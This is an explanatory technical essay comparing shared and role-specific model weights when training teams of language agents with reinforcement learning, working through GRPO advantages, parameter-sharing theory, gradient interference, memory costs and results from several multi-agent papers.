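# One Model in Many Roles or a Separate Model for Each: Training Teams of Language Agents

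## What it means for language agents to share a model

A language agent is a large language model working inside a loop. A program gives the model a task, carries out the actions its output calls for, such as running code, and feeds the results back for another round. Developers often combine several agents into a team, each with its own job. The agents can all use one model, with different instructions for each job, or each job can have its own model. If nobody trains the team, the choice depends mainly on cost and which models are available. The choice matters more when the team is trained, because it then determines which agents learn from which experience.

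*Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the University of California, San Diego and Intel, describes training a pair of agents, a coder and a tester. Both start from the same description of a programming problem. The coder writes a Python program, and the tester writes a test case, which is an input and the output that a correct program should print for it. The system then runs the program on that input. If the printed output differs from the expected output, both agents receive a record of the mismatch and try again. The coder is prompted to decide whether the test is right and to change the program if it is; otherwise the program can stay the same. The tester is also prompted to decide whether the test is right. The loop stops when the program and test agree, or after four turns. A wrong program can pass a wrong test, so agreement doesn't prove that either is correct.

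A role is a job in the team, such as coder or tester, defined by the agent's prompt and what the workflow shows the agent. The workflow is the schedule of who acts when and what passes from one agent to the next. A policy is the model viewed as a rule that maps what an agent sees to a probability for each possible output. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, determine that rule. Because the prompt is part of what the agent sees, a single policy can write programs in one call and tests in the next. A shared policy is one set of weights used for every role and trained on the experience of all of them. With role-specific policies, each role has its own set of weights, trained only on that role's experience.

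### Learning from a reward at the end

In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a scoring rule assigns it a number (the reward), and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward outputs more likely. The rule often scores only the end result. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, describes a model named R1-Zero that learned this way. A checker compared its final answer with the known solution, or a compiler ran its code against predefined tests, and a second reward covered the required format. No rule scored the quality of the reasoning. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Such a reward does not identify which of the thousands of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) in an answer contributed to it or, in a team,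 which agent did.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Any method of this kind needs a standard by which a reward counts as good or bad. The older proximal policy optimization trains a second network to predict the reward. GRPO drops that network, samples several outputs for the same prompt, and measures each output against its group. The result is the output's advantage:

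Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₖ)) / std(r₁, …, rₖ)

Here rᵢ is the reward of output i, k is the number of outputs in the group, and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. Take k = 4, the group size in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. The coder writes four programs for one problem and only the first passes, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √0.1875, or about 0.433. The passing program gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failing program gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Other groups of four come out like this:

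| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The last row shows a known weakness. *RePO* (2025) points out that a group with equal rewards gives no signal, which happens most when problems are far too easy or far too hard, or when the policy's outputs have grown too similar. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation also introduces a bias. When nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it enlarges the advantages.

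For each token, the training program divides the probability under the new weights by the probability under the weights that produced the output, then multiplies this ratio by the output's advantage, which is the same for every token in the output. Raising the total of these products makes the tokens of good outputs more likely and those of bad outputs less likely. A clipping rule keeps each step small by removing the incentive to push the ratio far from 1, and a penalty in the original method keeps the policy close to a reference copy. *DeepSeekMath* averages over the tokens in each output first, then over the outputs. Most current training libraries average over all the tokens in a group, according to *PrAg-PO* (2026), so long outputs count more.

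All of this assumes that the outputs in a group answer the same prompt, but in a team the prompts diverge after the first turn. By the second turn, the coder's prompt contains its first program and the results of the tester's first test. Four runs of one problem then produce four different prompts, so each group shrinks to a single output with nothing to compare it with. Zhao and colleagues get around this with a variant called AT-GRPO, which forms a separate group for each agent at each turn. The training system samples four candidates from the current agent on the same prompt, scores them, computes their advantages, and continues the episode from the best one. This is easy for code, because the reference tests can score a program at any turn.

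### N agents and M sets of weights

One piece of notation from Zhao and colleagues covers all the arrangements. A team has N agents and M sets of weights, where M lies anywhere between 1 and N. A mapping σ assigns agent i to weight set σ(i). Each agent i collects a dataset Dᵢ that holds its groups of outputs with their advantages. The training batch for weight set m pools the datasets of all the agents that use it:

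Bₘ = the union of all Dᵢ with σ(i) = m

When M = 1, all agents share the same weights, and data from every role go into one update. When M = N, each agent has its own weights, which are updated only on that agent's data.

One training step for the coder and the tester shows the difference. Suppose the coder's four programs pass all, half, half and none of the reference tests, and a known correct solution passes only one of the tester's four test cases. If these results are the only rewards, the coder's advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and the tester's are +1.73 for the test case the solution passes and −0.58 for each of the other three. The best program passes the best test case, so the episode ends; if it had failed, a second turn would have added two more groups. Up to this point, the procedure is the same for any M.

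The next step is to update the weights. Let g_C be the gradient from the coder's group, meaning the direction in which a small change to the weights most improves the training objective, and let g_T be the gradient from the tester's group. Under a shared policy, all eight outputs enter one batch, and the single set of weights moves along the average, (g_C + g_T) / 2. Under role-specific policies, the coder's weights move along g_C and the tester's weights along g_T. The advantages are the same in both cases, because each group contains only one role and programs are never compared with tests.

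Zhao and colleagues start both arrangements from the same base model, so the gradients in the first step differ only through random sampling, and the arrangements diverge only with the update. In the second step, the shared policy writes tests with weights that training on the coder's programs has helped change. Each role benefits from the other's training if g_C and g_T point in similar directions, but the gradients partly cancel if they point in opposite directions. Separate weights prevent both effects, but they do not isolate the roles, because a better coder produces different programs, which change the mismatch records in the tester's prompt.

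### The degrees between the extremes

Many teams involve no joint training. In AutoGen and MetaGPT, frameworks that Zhao and colleagues give as examples, prompts assign roles to a shared model at run time. *Three-Level Agent Specialization*, a documentation page for PettingLLMs, the software behind *Stronger-MAS*, stresses that role prompts work equally well with training: the prompts distinguish the roles while reinforcement learning updates the shared model. The page also describes giving each role its own adapter, a small trainable addition to a frozen base model (usually by low-rank adaptation, or LoRA), or a fully separate model.

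| Arrangement | What the coder's reward changes | Relation between coder and tester |
|---|---|---|
| One trained model with role prompts | The weights that both roles use | Same model |
| Role adapters on a frozen base | The coder's adapter | Same base, with a small part of its own for each role |
| Full copies of one base, trained apart | The coder's copy | Same lineage, separate weights |
| Models of different lineage | The coder's model | Separate weights and separate histories |
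| One role trained, the others frozen | The coder's weights, or nothing if the coder is frozen | Depends on the models chosen |

A team can combine shared and separate models. For example, three testers can share one set of weights while a coder uses another, which makes N = 4 agents and M = 2 models. The PettingLLMs software also lets some agents run on adapters while others have a full model.

Models with separate weights can still share a lineage, meaning the base model and training history from which they descend. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the role-specific policies begin as identical copies of one Qwen3 model, with 1.7 or 8 billion parameters, and then train for 150 steps. Both copies start with the base model's systematic mistakes, and separating them does not by itself remove those mistakes. Models with different names can also be related. The PettingLLMs documentation illustrates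 full separation with Qwen2.5-Math for a reasoning agent and Qwen2.5-Coder for a tool-using agent, which belong to the same model family. Another example on the same page pairs Meta's CodeLlama as coder with OpenAI's GPT-4 as verifier. These models come from different developers and are much closer to having separate lineages. Most experiments that compare "separate" models use copies of one base, so they measure the effects of separate training but are weak evidence about teams of unrelated models.

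Freezing is a decision about training and can be combined with any choice of models. A developer might train the tester against a coder whose weights stay fixed, so that the coder's behaviour does not change between updates. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Egorov and Kochenderfer, 2017) describes a simple version of this outside language, in which simulated pursuers learned to surround evaders that kept moving at random. If a frozen coder and a trained tester start from the same base model, the team ends up with two different sets of weights, although only the tester has learned from the work.

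### Weights, context and reward

Designers can share weights, context or reward, and each of these is a separate choice. Discussions of "shared" agents often run them together.

An agent's context is what it sees. Sharing weights does not give two agents a common memory. The coder's reasoning reaches the tester only if the workflow copies it into the tester's prompt. In Zhao and colleagues' coding workflow, the tester's revision prompt shows the test case and the differing output of the coder's program. Their path-planning workflow shares more, and the planning agent reads the full code that the tool-using agent wrote along with its output. Both prompts are the same whether the two agents run on one set of weights or two.

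*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, 1993) already treated sharing observations separately from sharing policies. In its simulations, hunters learned to catch randomly moving prey on a grid. A scout that could not catch prey passed its observations to a hunter, which gave the hunter more context without changing whose policy it used. The hunter then needed fewer steps to catch the prey. But when two hunters with a very short field of vision scouted for each other, the extra information slowed their training, because a short-sighted partner could not keep the prey in view for long enough.

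Rewards can also be shared or individual. Zhao and colleagues give each agent the sum of a team reward and a local reward. For the coding pair, the team reward is the share of reference tests that the program passes. The coder's local reward is mostly that same share, while the tester's depends largely on whether a reference solution passes the tester's cases. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each candidate's reward. If the program is already fixed when the tester's four candidates are scored, the team reward adds the same amount to all four and cancels out, so only the local reward distinguishes good tests from bad ones.

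Sharing rewards and sharing weights are separate choices. Gupta and colleagues describe a "concurrent" scheme in which each agent learns its own policy from a joint reward. Chu and Ye, in *Parameter Sharing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), define reward sharing separately from network sharing and allow interchangeable agents to share a network without sharing a reward.

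### From hunters on a grid to language models

Researchers call the sharing of weights parameter sharing, and an early form of it appears in another of Tan's experiments, in which two hunters used and updated one policy. They learned much faster than two independent hunters, because the policy received twice as many updates at each step, but they ended at the same level of skill. Tan regarded this as an option only for hunters of the same kind. Hunters of different kinds could keep their own policies and send each other complete records of successful hunts, if each could interpret the other's records.

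Tan's hunters stored their policies in tables. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, and in 2017 Chu and Ye applied parameter sharing to such networks, as did Gupta and colleagues. Gupta and colleagues trained one network on all the agents' experience and added each agent's index number to its observations, so that the network could act differently for different agents. Their training objective contains the ratio π_new(a | o, m) / π_old(a | o, m), where a is the action, o the observation and m the index. GRPO uses a ratio of the same form, and in a language team the role prompt replaces m. Some designs shared only part of the network. *Decentralized Deep Reinforcement Learning for Network Level Traffic Signal Control* (2020) describes agents with shared lower layers and separate upper layers, an arrangement that role adapters resemble. It lists a shared store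 of experience as another option for similar agents.

Christianos and colleagues, in *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (2021), compared their own method with no sharing, full sharing, and full sharing with an index. They expected little of full sharing without an index, since the agents then have no way to develop different behaviour. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had meanwhile proved how much a label can achieve. Once every observation carries the number of the agent that receives it, the observations of agent 1 and agent 2 never coincide. One can therefore define a single policy that reads the number i and does what agent i's best individual policy would do:

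π*((o, i), a) = πᵢ*(o, a)

A labelled shared policy can in principle match any collection of separate policies. Terry and colleagues prove only that a suitable combined policy exists, although they present the result as a guarantee that training can converge to optimal policies. A real network may never reach the combined policy, because it has limited capacity and learns through gradients that mix the roles' data.

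An instruction to write unit tests steers a pretrained language model from the first step of training, while an agent index is an arbitrary number until training attaches some behaviour to it. "No sharing" also means something different for language agents, because separate agents usually begin as the same model, whereas separate networks in the older research usually began from different random weights.

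When the roles compete, parameter sharing is a form of self-play, which is training in which one model takes every side of an interaction and learns from the outcome. Terry and colleagues note that full sharing with a label amounts to naive self-play in a competitive game. It is "naive" because the opponent is always the current model, never an earlier version. Suppose the tester earns a point whenever a valid test breaks the coder's program, and the coder earns a point whenever the program survives. With a shared policy, one model plays both sides, and every update draws on both. The two rewards are exactly opposed, but the updates do not simply cancel, because the coder's reward acts on the probabilities of programs and the tester's reward on the probabilities of tests. The model can improve at both jobs, and each improvement makes the other job harder. SPIRAL, a 2025 method that Zhao and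 colleagues cite, trains a single language model on zero-sum games in this way. If the two sides have separate weights, the same game is played between two learners, and neither side's experience updates the other's weights.

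## The case for one model in every role

In several recent systems that train one model for every role, a lead agent divides up a task and sub-agents carry out the pieces. *WideSeek-R1* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) applies this structure to requests for large tables of facts. The lead agent's only tool starts up to ten sub-agents at a time. Each sub-agent receives a written subtask, searches for and reads documents for up to 20 turns, and returns its findings. All the agents run on one Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, but each has its own context, so the lead agent sees the findings without the documents behind them. A scoring rule compares the finished table with a reference table. GRPO compares the whole run with other runs for the same request and gives the same advantage to every token that any agent wrote in that run.

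*Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) drops the fixed division between lead agent and sub-agent. Any agent can start new copies of itself, and those copies can start more, up to a set depth. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses a planner and workers that differ only in their prompts, and calls this "parameter-sharing self-play". Four arguments support using one model in every role. They rest on different premises, and some have stronger evidence than others.

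### Pooled experience

If a lead agent starts ten sub-agents once, the run contains eleven trajectories, each the record of one agent's work from start to finish. A shared policy learns from all eleven, while a separate lead model would learn from only one. The argument for sharing assumes that the roles have skills in common, such as following instructions and calling tools in the right format, which the model then needs to learn only once. It also assumes that an update which helps one role seldom harms another. *Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization* (MATPO; Mo, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a planner and a web-searching worker in one model, partly to find out whether experience from several roles helps the model.

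Roles are most likely to share skills when they do similar work. One of Gandhi and colleagues' tests is a crafting game in which making an item may first require making its ingredients. An agent can delegate an ingredient to a copy of itself, which faces a smaller version of the same problem. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that most of their subtasks resembled the parent task in this way, and that real work often involves different jobs, such as retrieval, verification and debugging.

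Pooling also lets the busiest role dominate the update. Gandhi and colleagues correct for this by weighting each trajectory according to its depth in the tree of agents:

w_d = N / ((D + 1) × N_d)

Here N is the number of trajectories in the batch, N_d is the number at depth d, and D is the greatest depth. Suppose a batch has 20 trajectories from lead agents (depth 0) and 180 from their sub-agents (depth 1). Each lead trajectory has a weight of 200 / (2 × 20) = 5, and each sub-agent trajectory has a weight of 200 / (2 × 180) ≈ 0.56, so the two levels have equal total weight. In a test on the crafting game, the weighted version solved 89% of problems and the unweighted version solved 75%.

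*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct claim that training a model for one job improves it at another. Before a parent agent delegates a subtask, it writes a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for success. The same model later scores the child agent's work against the rubric, and the score serves as the child's reward. Separate updates train the model to write rubrics that rank verified successes above failures. Adding this training raised success from 72.26% to 74.84% on the crafting game and from 51.10% to 60.26% on TextWorld-Sync, a set of text-based coordination tasks. Lyu and colleagues conclude that learning to judge subtasks makes the model better at solving them, because the same weights do both.

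But a better rubric also gives the solver a better reward, and a separate model trained to write rubrics could provide that too. Another experiment by Lyu and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of the shared weights. It adds rubric training to Gandhi and colleagues' method but doesn't change how the solver is rewarded. Success on the crafting game rose from 68.93% to 72.47%, but on TextWorld-Sync it fell from 51.93% to 45.62%. Lyu and colleagues say this is because rubric training helps only when the rubrics also provide the solver's reward. If so, much of the gain on TextWorld-Sync came through the reward, and the case for transfer through shared weights is weaker than their conclusion suggests.

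### Different behaviour from the same weights

Terry and colleagues prove that a shared policy with agent labels can match any set of separate policies, so one network can in principle behave differently in each role. The policy must be flexible enough to represent all the separate ones, and every agent that needs to behave differently must have its own label. Ordinary networks also need inputs and outputs of a fixed size, so Terry and colleagues pad the smaller ones with zeros. Language agents don't need the padding because they already read and write the same tokens. Their label is the role prompt. Two testers with the same prompt and the same problem therefore have the same probabilities for every output, and can differ only through random sampling. For the same reason, unlabelled agents cannot reliably succeed in a simple two-action game that requires them to choose differently.

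The proof doesn't show that training will find such a policy, and Terry and colleagues' own experiments suggest that this depends on details that make no difference to the theorem. They trained shared policies on five video games, tried several ways of marking an agent's type on the screen image, and tuned the other training settings at the same time. In Prospector, where two types of agent have different observations and actions, the three best configurations all added an all-black or all-white image layer, depending on the agent's type. Their average rewards were 40.13, 29.33 and 29.09, while the best configuration with any other label reached 12.23. The other settings also varied, so the label may not account for the whole gap. In Entombed Cooperative, where the two agents are identical, six of the ten best configurations had no label.

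Xu and colleagues trained one language model to act as both the lead agent and the sub-agents. To test how well it had learned each role, they assigned either the trained model or the original Qwen3 model to each, in all four combinations. Using the trained model in only one role improved the accuracy of individual table entries by a similar amount whichever role it was, and using it in both worked best. One network had therefore become better at both roles. The experiment doesn't show whether two separately trained networks would have improved more, because every trained agent had the same weights.

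### A partner that improves at the same pace

Reinforcement learning needs outcomes that vary. A model that always loses to a stronger opponent, or always beats a weaker one, gets the same reward every game, and under GRPO equal rewards produce no learning signal. When one model plays both sides, the opponent improves with every update, so the games get harder as the learner gets better. Self-RedTeam, a safety-training method in which one model plays both attacker and defender, relies on the same idea.

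*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared self-play with training against a fixed opponent, using 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models trained on either Tic-Tac-Toe or Kuhn Poker, a very small poker game. The fixed opponent in Tic-Tac-Toe was a search algorithm that simulated 100 continuations. In Kuhn Poker it was a Nash equilibrium policy, which no opponent can exploit. Each model then played 1,000 games of every type, including types it had not trained on. It played the competitive games against strong programs and the two versions of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, with itself. Scores are scaled so that 0 is the worst performance observed and 100 is the theoretical best. Where scores are paired, the first is for moving first and the second for moving second.

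| Test game | Tic-Tac-Toe model, self-play | Tic-Tac-Toe model, fixed opponent | Kuhn Poker model, self-play | Kuhn Poker model, fixed opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 75.30 / 32.10 | 88.00 / 41.95 | 69.85 / 25.50 | 0 / 0 |
| Kuhn Poker | 74.15 / 3.42 | 63.15 / 28.84 | 79.04 / 22.49 | 76.19 / 15.64 |
| Mini Hanabi | 50.48 | 34.93 | 44.98 | 0 |
| Connect Four | 30.65 / 14.85 | 20.35 / 5.65 | 27.60 / 12.70 | 0 / 0 |
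| Leduc Hold'em | 58.36 / 27.65 | 47.38 / 35.55 | 63.94 / 62.10 | 0 / 0 |
| Simple Hanabi | 29.75 | 12.22 | 29.35 | 0 |

Training against a fixed opponent produced a better Tic-Tac-Toe player than self-play did, but the test opponents included the search program that this model had trained against. Self-play transferred better to most of the other games, with exceptions when the model played second in the two poker games. The model trained on Kuhn Poker against a fixed policy scored zero in every other game, which looks more like a general breakdown than narrow specialisation. The choice of opponent may have contributed, because many strategies earn the same average reward against a Nash policy, so the rewards do little to steer training toward any one of them.

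Yuan and colleagues attribute their result to the adaptive curriculum of self-play. Their experiment compares training partners and doesn't isolate the effect of sharing weights. The fixed programs differed from the self-play opponent in strength and style as well as in being unable to learn. Two models with separate weights, each learning against the other, would also provide improving partners, but the experiment didn't include such a pair. The specific advantage of sharing weights would be that neither side could get ahead by receiving more or better updates, though the shared model can still be good at one role and poor at another.

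In cooperative teams, the curriculum can come from the tasks themselves. When an agent in Gandhi and colleagues' system splits a hard problem, its copies practise on easier ones, and their successes update the same weights that are used on the next hard problem. If parents and children had separate weights, the easier practice would train only the children. Gandhi and colleagues trained on crafting problems of medium difficulty and tested on harder ones. The recursive agents solved 88% of the hard problems, compared with 20% for a single agent trained with the same limit on context length. This gap doesn't measure the effect of the curriculum alone, because the recursive system also divides the work during testing and gives each subtask its own reward during training.

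### One model to store, serve and update

The argument that sharing one model saves memory needs the fewest assumptions. At the common two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model with 8 billion parameters take up 16 GB, so separate models for three roles would take up 48 GB. Training needs more memory because the widely used Adam optimiser keeps two running averages for every parameter, and many training programs also keep a more precise copy of the weights.

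| Held in memory | Bytes per parameter | One shared model | Three separate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 | 16 GB | 48 GB |
| Gradients | 2 | 16 GB | 48 GB |
| Precise copy of the weights | 4 | 32 GB | 96 GB |
| Adam's running averages | 8 | 64 GB | 192 GB |
| Total for training | 16 | 128 GB | 384 GB |

Serving the trained team requires only the memory in the first row, which is 16 GB for one shared model and 48 GB for three separate models. Both arrangements also need memory for the text that each agent is processing, and sharing a model reduces neither that memory nor the number of tokens the agents must generate. Sharing also saves less memory if the alternative is a separate adapter for each role. Three adapters of 80 million parameters each, 1% of the base, would need about 4 GB for training at 16 bytes per parameter, on top of 16 GB for one frozen base model.

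Separate models also make it harder to keep hardware in use. Mo and colleagues point out that a planner and K separately trained workers require K + 1 text-generation engines with uneven workloads, while a single model needs one engine and works with existing training software. In WideSeek-R1, the lead agent waits until all its sub-agents have finished. Hardware reserved for a separate lead model would sit idle during the wait, whereas a shared model can use the same hardware to run the sub-agents. The waste could be large because generating the agents' outputs took nearly 90% of each training step. Even with one 4-billion-parameter model, Xu and colleagues needed about 3,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia H100 chips.

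### Comparisons with separate weights

These systems provide little direct evidence on whether sharing one model is better than training separate ones. WideSeek-R1 scored 40.0% for the accuracy of table entries on a benchmark of 200 tasks, compared with 28.1% for a single agent trained on the same data with the same tools. Mo and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18.38% over single-agent baselines. Both results favour a trained team over one agent, but a team with separate weights might have done as well.

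Wan, Li and colleagues (2025) did make the comparison, on a small scale, in *ReMA*. In their system for solving mathematics problems, one agent plans and monitors the work and another carries out the reasoning. They trained it on 133 problems, 19 from each of seven types. All the configurations eventually reached nearly 100% accuracy on these training problems, but the version with shared weights converged "noticeably faster". Tan had found the same pattern in 1993 with hunters that shared a policy.

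The result is hard to attribute to sharing alone. The procedure that Wan and colleagues describe for separate weights trains one agent while the other stays frozen, then swaps them, whereas the shared version updates both roles at once. Separate models updated simultaneously might have closed some of the gap. Accuracy on the training problems is also weak evidence of accuracy on new ones. Wan and colleagues shared weights in this version for practical reasons, to avoid swapping models in and out of the processors' memory and to leave room for larger batches. For their main experiments, in which the two agents exchange only one message, they used two separate copies of the same base model. With Qwen2.5-7B, that pair averaged 53.09% across seven mathematics benchmarks, against 50.48% for a single agent trained by reinforcement learning.

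## The case for a separate model in each role

Supporters of separate models argue that the roles in a team need different behaviour, and that one set of weights is poorly suited to learning all of it. Zhong, Kuba and colleagues (2023) make both arguments for simulated robots and video games in *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In one simple game they describe, agents that share a policy and have no labels to tell them apart fall further behind agents with separate policies as the team grows.

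### A game that identical agents usually lose

An even number of agents each choose 0 or 1 without seeing the others' choices. The team scores 1 if everyone in the first half picks one value and everyone in the second half picks the other, and 0 otherwise. Agents with separate policies can score 1 every time, because the first half can learn to always choose 0 and the second half to always choose 1.

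Now suppose that all the agents use one policy and have no labels. They all see the same thing, so each chooses 0 with the same probability, θ. For the first half to choose 0 and the second half to choose 1, n/2 agents must pick 0 and n/2 must pick 1, which happens with probability θ^(n/2) × (1 − θ)^(n/2). The reverse pattern is equally likely, so the expected score is:

J(θ) = 2 × [θ(1 − θ)]^(n/2)

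The product θ(1 − θ) is largest when θ = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. The best score a shared policy can reach is therefore 2 × (1/4)^(n/2), or 2/2ⁿ. Two agents reach half of the optimum, four reach an eighth, and ten reach less than 0.2%. A deterministic shared policy scores zero because all the agents make the same choice.

A role label removes this limit. If each agent's input states which half it belongs to, one policy can choose 0 for the first half and 1 for the second, and the team wins every time. This is a simple case of the theorem by Terry and colleagues. A coder and a tester have different role prompts, so the game gives no reason to avoid a shared policy for them. The limit still applies to agents with identical prompts, such as several sub-agents that receive the same subtask and need to try different approaches.

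Zhong and colleagues accept that giving every agent a label eases the problem, but they object that roles with different abilities and goals can still interfere with each other's learning.

### When one role's update harms another

Gradient interference occurs when an update that improves one role makes another role worse. In the earlier training step, g_C was the gradient from the coder's programs and g_T the gradient from the tester's test cases. A shared policy moves a small distance η along their average. The tester's objective then changes by approximately:

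η × g_T · (g_C + g_T) / 2 = (η/2) × (|g_T|² + g_C · g_T)

The dot product g_C · g_T is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions and negative when they conflict. A mild conflict only slows the tester's progress, but the tester gets worse if the dot product falls below −|g_T|².

In a model with only two weights, the coder's gradient might be g_C = (4, 1) and the tester's g_T = (−1, 1). A step along their average, (1.5, 1), with learning rate η improves the coder's objective by 7η and lowers the tester's by 0.5η. With its own weights, the tester would have improved by 2η. The shared update favors the coder because its gradient is larger, not because its work matters more to the team. Role labels don't rule this out, since the coder's and tester's outputs still depend on many of the same weights.

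Zhong and colleagues' most striking example is a simulated human body whose parts are controlled by 17 agents. MAPPO, a widely used method that shared one policy among the agents, failed completely, while HAPPO, their own method with separate policies, learned to make the body walk. On five simpler robot tasks, MAPPO trailed HAPPO by much less.

The two methods also differ in how they update the agents, so sharing may not explain the whole gap. On three tasks with robot hands, both methods used separate policies and HAPPO still beat MAPPO. A better test compared HAPPO with and without weight sharing and changed nothing else. On a walking robot controlled by either two or six agents, the shared version settled on worse policies, and the difference was larger with six agents. This test is still somewhat biased towards separate policies, because the theory behind HAPPO assumes them.

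Sharing did little harm when the agents had similar jobs. In StarCraft battles between teams of mostly similar units, HAPPO and MAPPO performed about equally well. *Parameter Sharing with Network Pruning for Scalable Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that labels improved a shared policy on two StarCraft maps with few agents, but not on a map with many agents or one with a mixed team, where they slowed training.

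The networks in these experiments were small and learned their tasks from scratch. A pretrained language model has far more capacity and already responds differently to different role prompts, so the results don't show how severe interference would be in a language team. In *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*, Liu, Chen and colleagues nevertheless object to sharing one model among language agents on the same grounds, that the agents' objectives conflict and that one model has limited capacity.

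Separate policies can also conflict because each agent's update may help only if the other agent stays the same. Zhong and colleagues give a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1. The team gets 2 points if they choose differently, 0 if both choose 0, and −1 if both choose 1. Suppose each currently chooses 0 with probability 0.7. With such a partner, choosing 0 earns an average of 0.6 points and choosing 1 earns 1.1. Both agents therefore switch to 1, and the team gets the worst score.

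HAPPO avoids this by updating the agents one after another, in random order. Once the first agent has switched to 1, the second does better by choosing 0, and the team gets 2 points.

### Specialists and smaller models

When a model has only one role, all its training can be for that role. Motwani, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *MALT*, argue that most teams need such training, because those teams rely on a general model prompted to play roles that are rare in its training data. Their system has a generator that answers a question, a verifier that criticises the answer, and a refiner that uses the answer and the criticism to write a final answer. All three start as Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters.

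The starting model plays all three roles to produce training data. It writes three answers to each question, three critiques of each answer and three refinements for each critique, which makes 27 refined final answers per question. Each final answer has a value of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The value of a critique is the average of its three refinements, and the value of a first answer is the average of its three critiques. For example, if the critiques of one answer lead to three, two and no correct refinements, their values are 1, 0.67 and 0, and the answer's value is 0.56. MALT treats anything above 0.5 as good, so the answer and the first two critiques count as good and the third critique as bad.

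This procedure gives each role its own training examples without anyone judging critiques by hand. Each role's model first learns to imitate the good examples for that role. The verifier and refiner then train on pairs of good and bad outputs using direct preference optimisation, which makes the good output more likely relative to the bad one. The generator skips this step because it lowered accuracy.

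In one example, a boy has two sisters and twice as many brothers, and he shares 12 sodas equally among his siblings. The generator counted four siblings and answered three sodas each, which the untrained verifier approved. After training, the verifier counted six siblings and corrected the answer to two.

Motwani and colleagues tested the system on two sets of math problems, MATH and GSM8K, and on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. "Voting" means the system runs three times and returns the most common answer.

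| System | MATH | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, one answer | 49.50% | 74.50% | 84.25% |
| Untrained model in three roles, with voting | 53.50% | 79.00% | 87.00% |
| Three role models trained only by imitation, with voting | 53.75% | 76.00% | 86.75% |
| MALT, without voting | 52.25% | 77.50% | 83.50% |
| MALT, with voting | 57.25% | 81.50% | 90.50% |

MALT's reported improvement of 15.66% on MATH is a relative gain over a single answer from the untrained model. Compared with the untrained model in the same three roles with the same voting, MALT gained 3.75 percentage points. Replacing any one of its trained models with the untrained one lowered accuracy on all three tests, so each role benefited from training.

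These results don't show that the roles needed separate weights, because none of the comparison systems trained one model on the examples from all three roles. The systems trained only by imitation also used a separate model for each role, and they did little better than the untrained model on MATH and worse on the other two tests. MALT's advantage over them must come from something other than separation, most likely from learning from bad outputs. Swapping trained models between roles would test specialisation more directly.

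*ACC-Collab* (Estornell, Yao and colleagues, 2024) trains a similar team of two specialists, one that answers and one that criticises. Multiagent finetuning trains copies of a model on different data, partly to keep their answers diverse.

Separate models can also differ in size, whereas a shared model has to be large enough for the hardest role. Suppose a lead agent writes 10% of a team's tokens and its sub-agents write the other 90%. The computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. If the lead agent needs 8 billion parameters but 1.7 billion are enough for the sub-agents, the team uses an average of 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 1.7 = 2.33 billion parameters per token. It would need about 29% as much computation as a team that used the larger model in every role.

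*SwarmResearch* (2026) describes an untrained team with this kind of division. Its sub-agents, which tried to improve solutions to open-ended problems, ran on Minimax-M2.5. That model struggled as the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others, even though in this experiment it only had to choose which earlier solution to build on. The developers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for that role instead. The two models come from different companies, so they differ in origin as well as in weights, unlike MALT's three copies of Llama.

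### Training together and running apart

Another argument for separate models concerns where the agents run. In centralised training with decentralised execution, training can use information from every agent, but each trained agent acts only on what it sees itself. Training often includes a critic, a model that predicts future reward and helps distinguish good actions from lucky outcomes. The critic is not needed after training.

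Liu and colleagues argue for teams of small, specialised models. The agents can run in parallel, and a developer can place them on different machines, which may help keep data private. A company could, for example, use its own computers to run the agent that reads confidential records. Motwani and colleagues add that dividing a problem leaves each agent with fewer possible actions to explore and makes it easier to tell which agent caused a result. They acknowledge that one central model could in principle simulate the whole team if the agents cooperate and can see everything.

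Some of the pairs in Liu and colleagues' experiments combine different models, such as Qwen3-4B-Instruct with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for a building game. Giving each agent its own critic worked about as well as a central critic on short tasks with frequent rewards. The central critic did better on tasks that were longer or had rare rewards, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the changing behaviour of the other agents.

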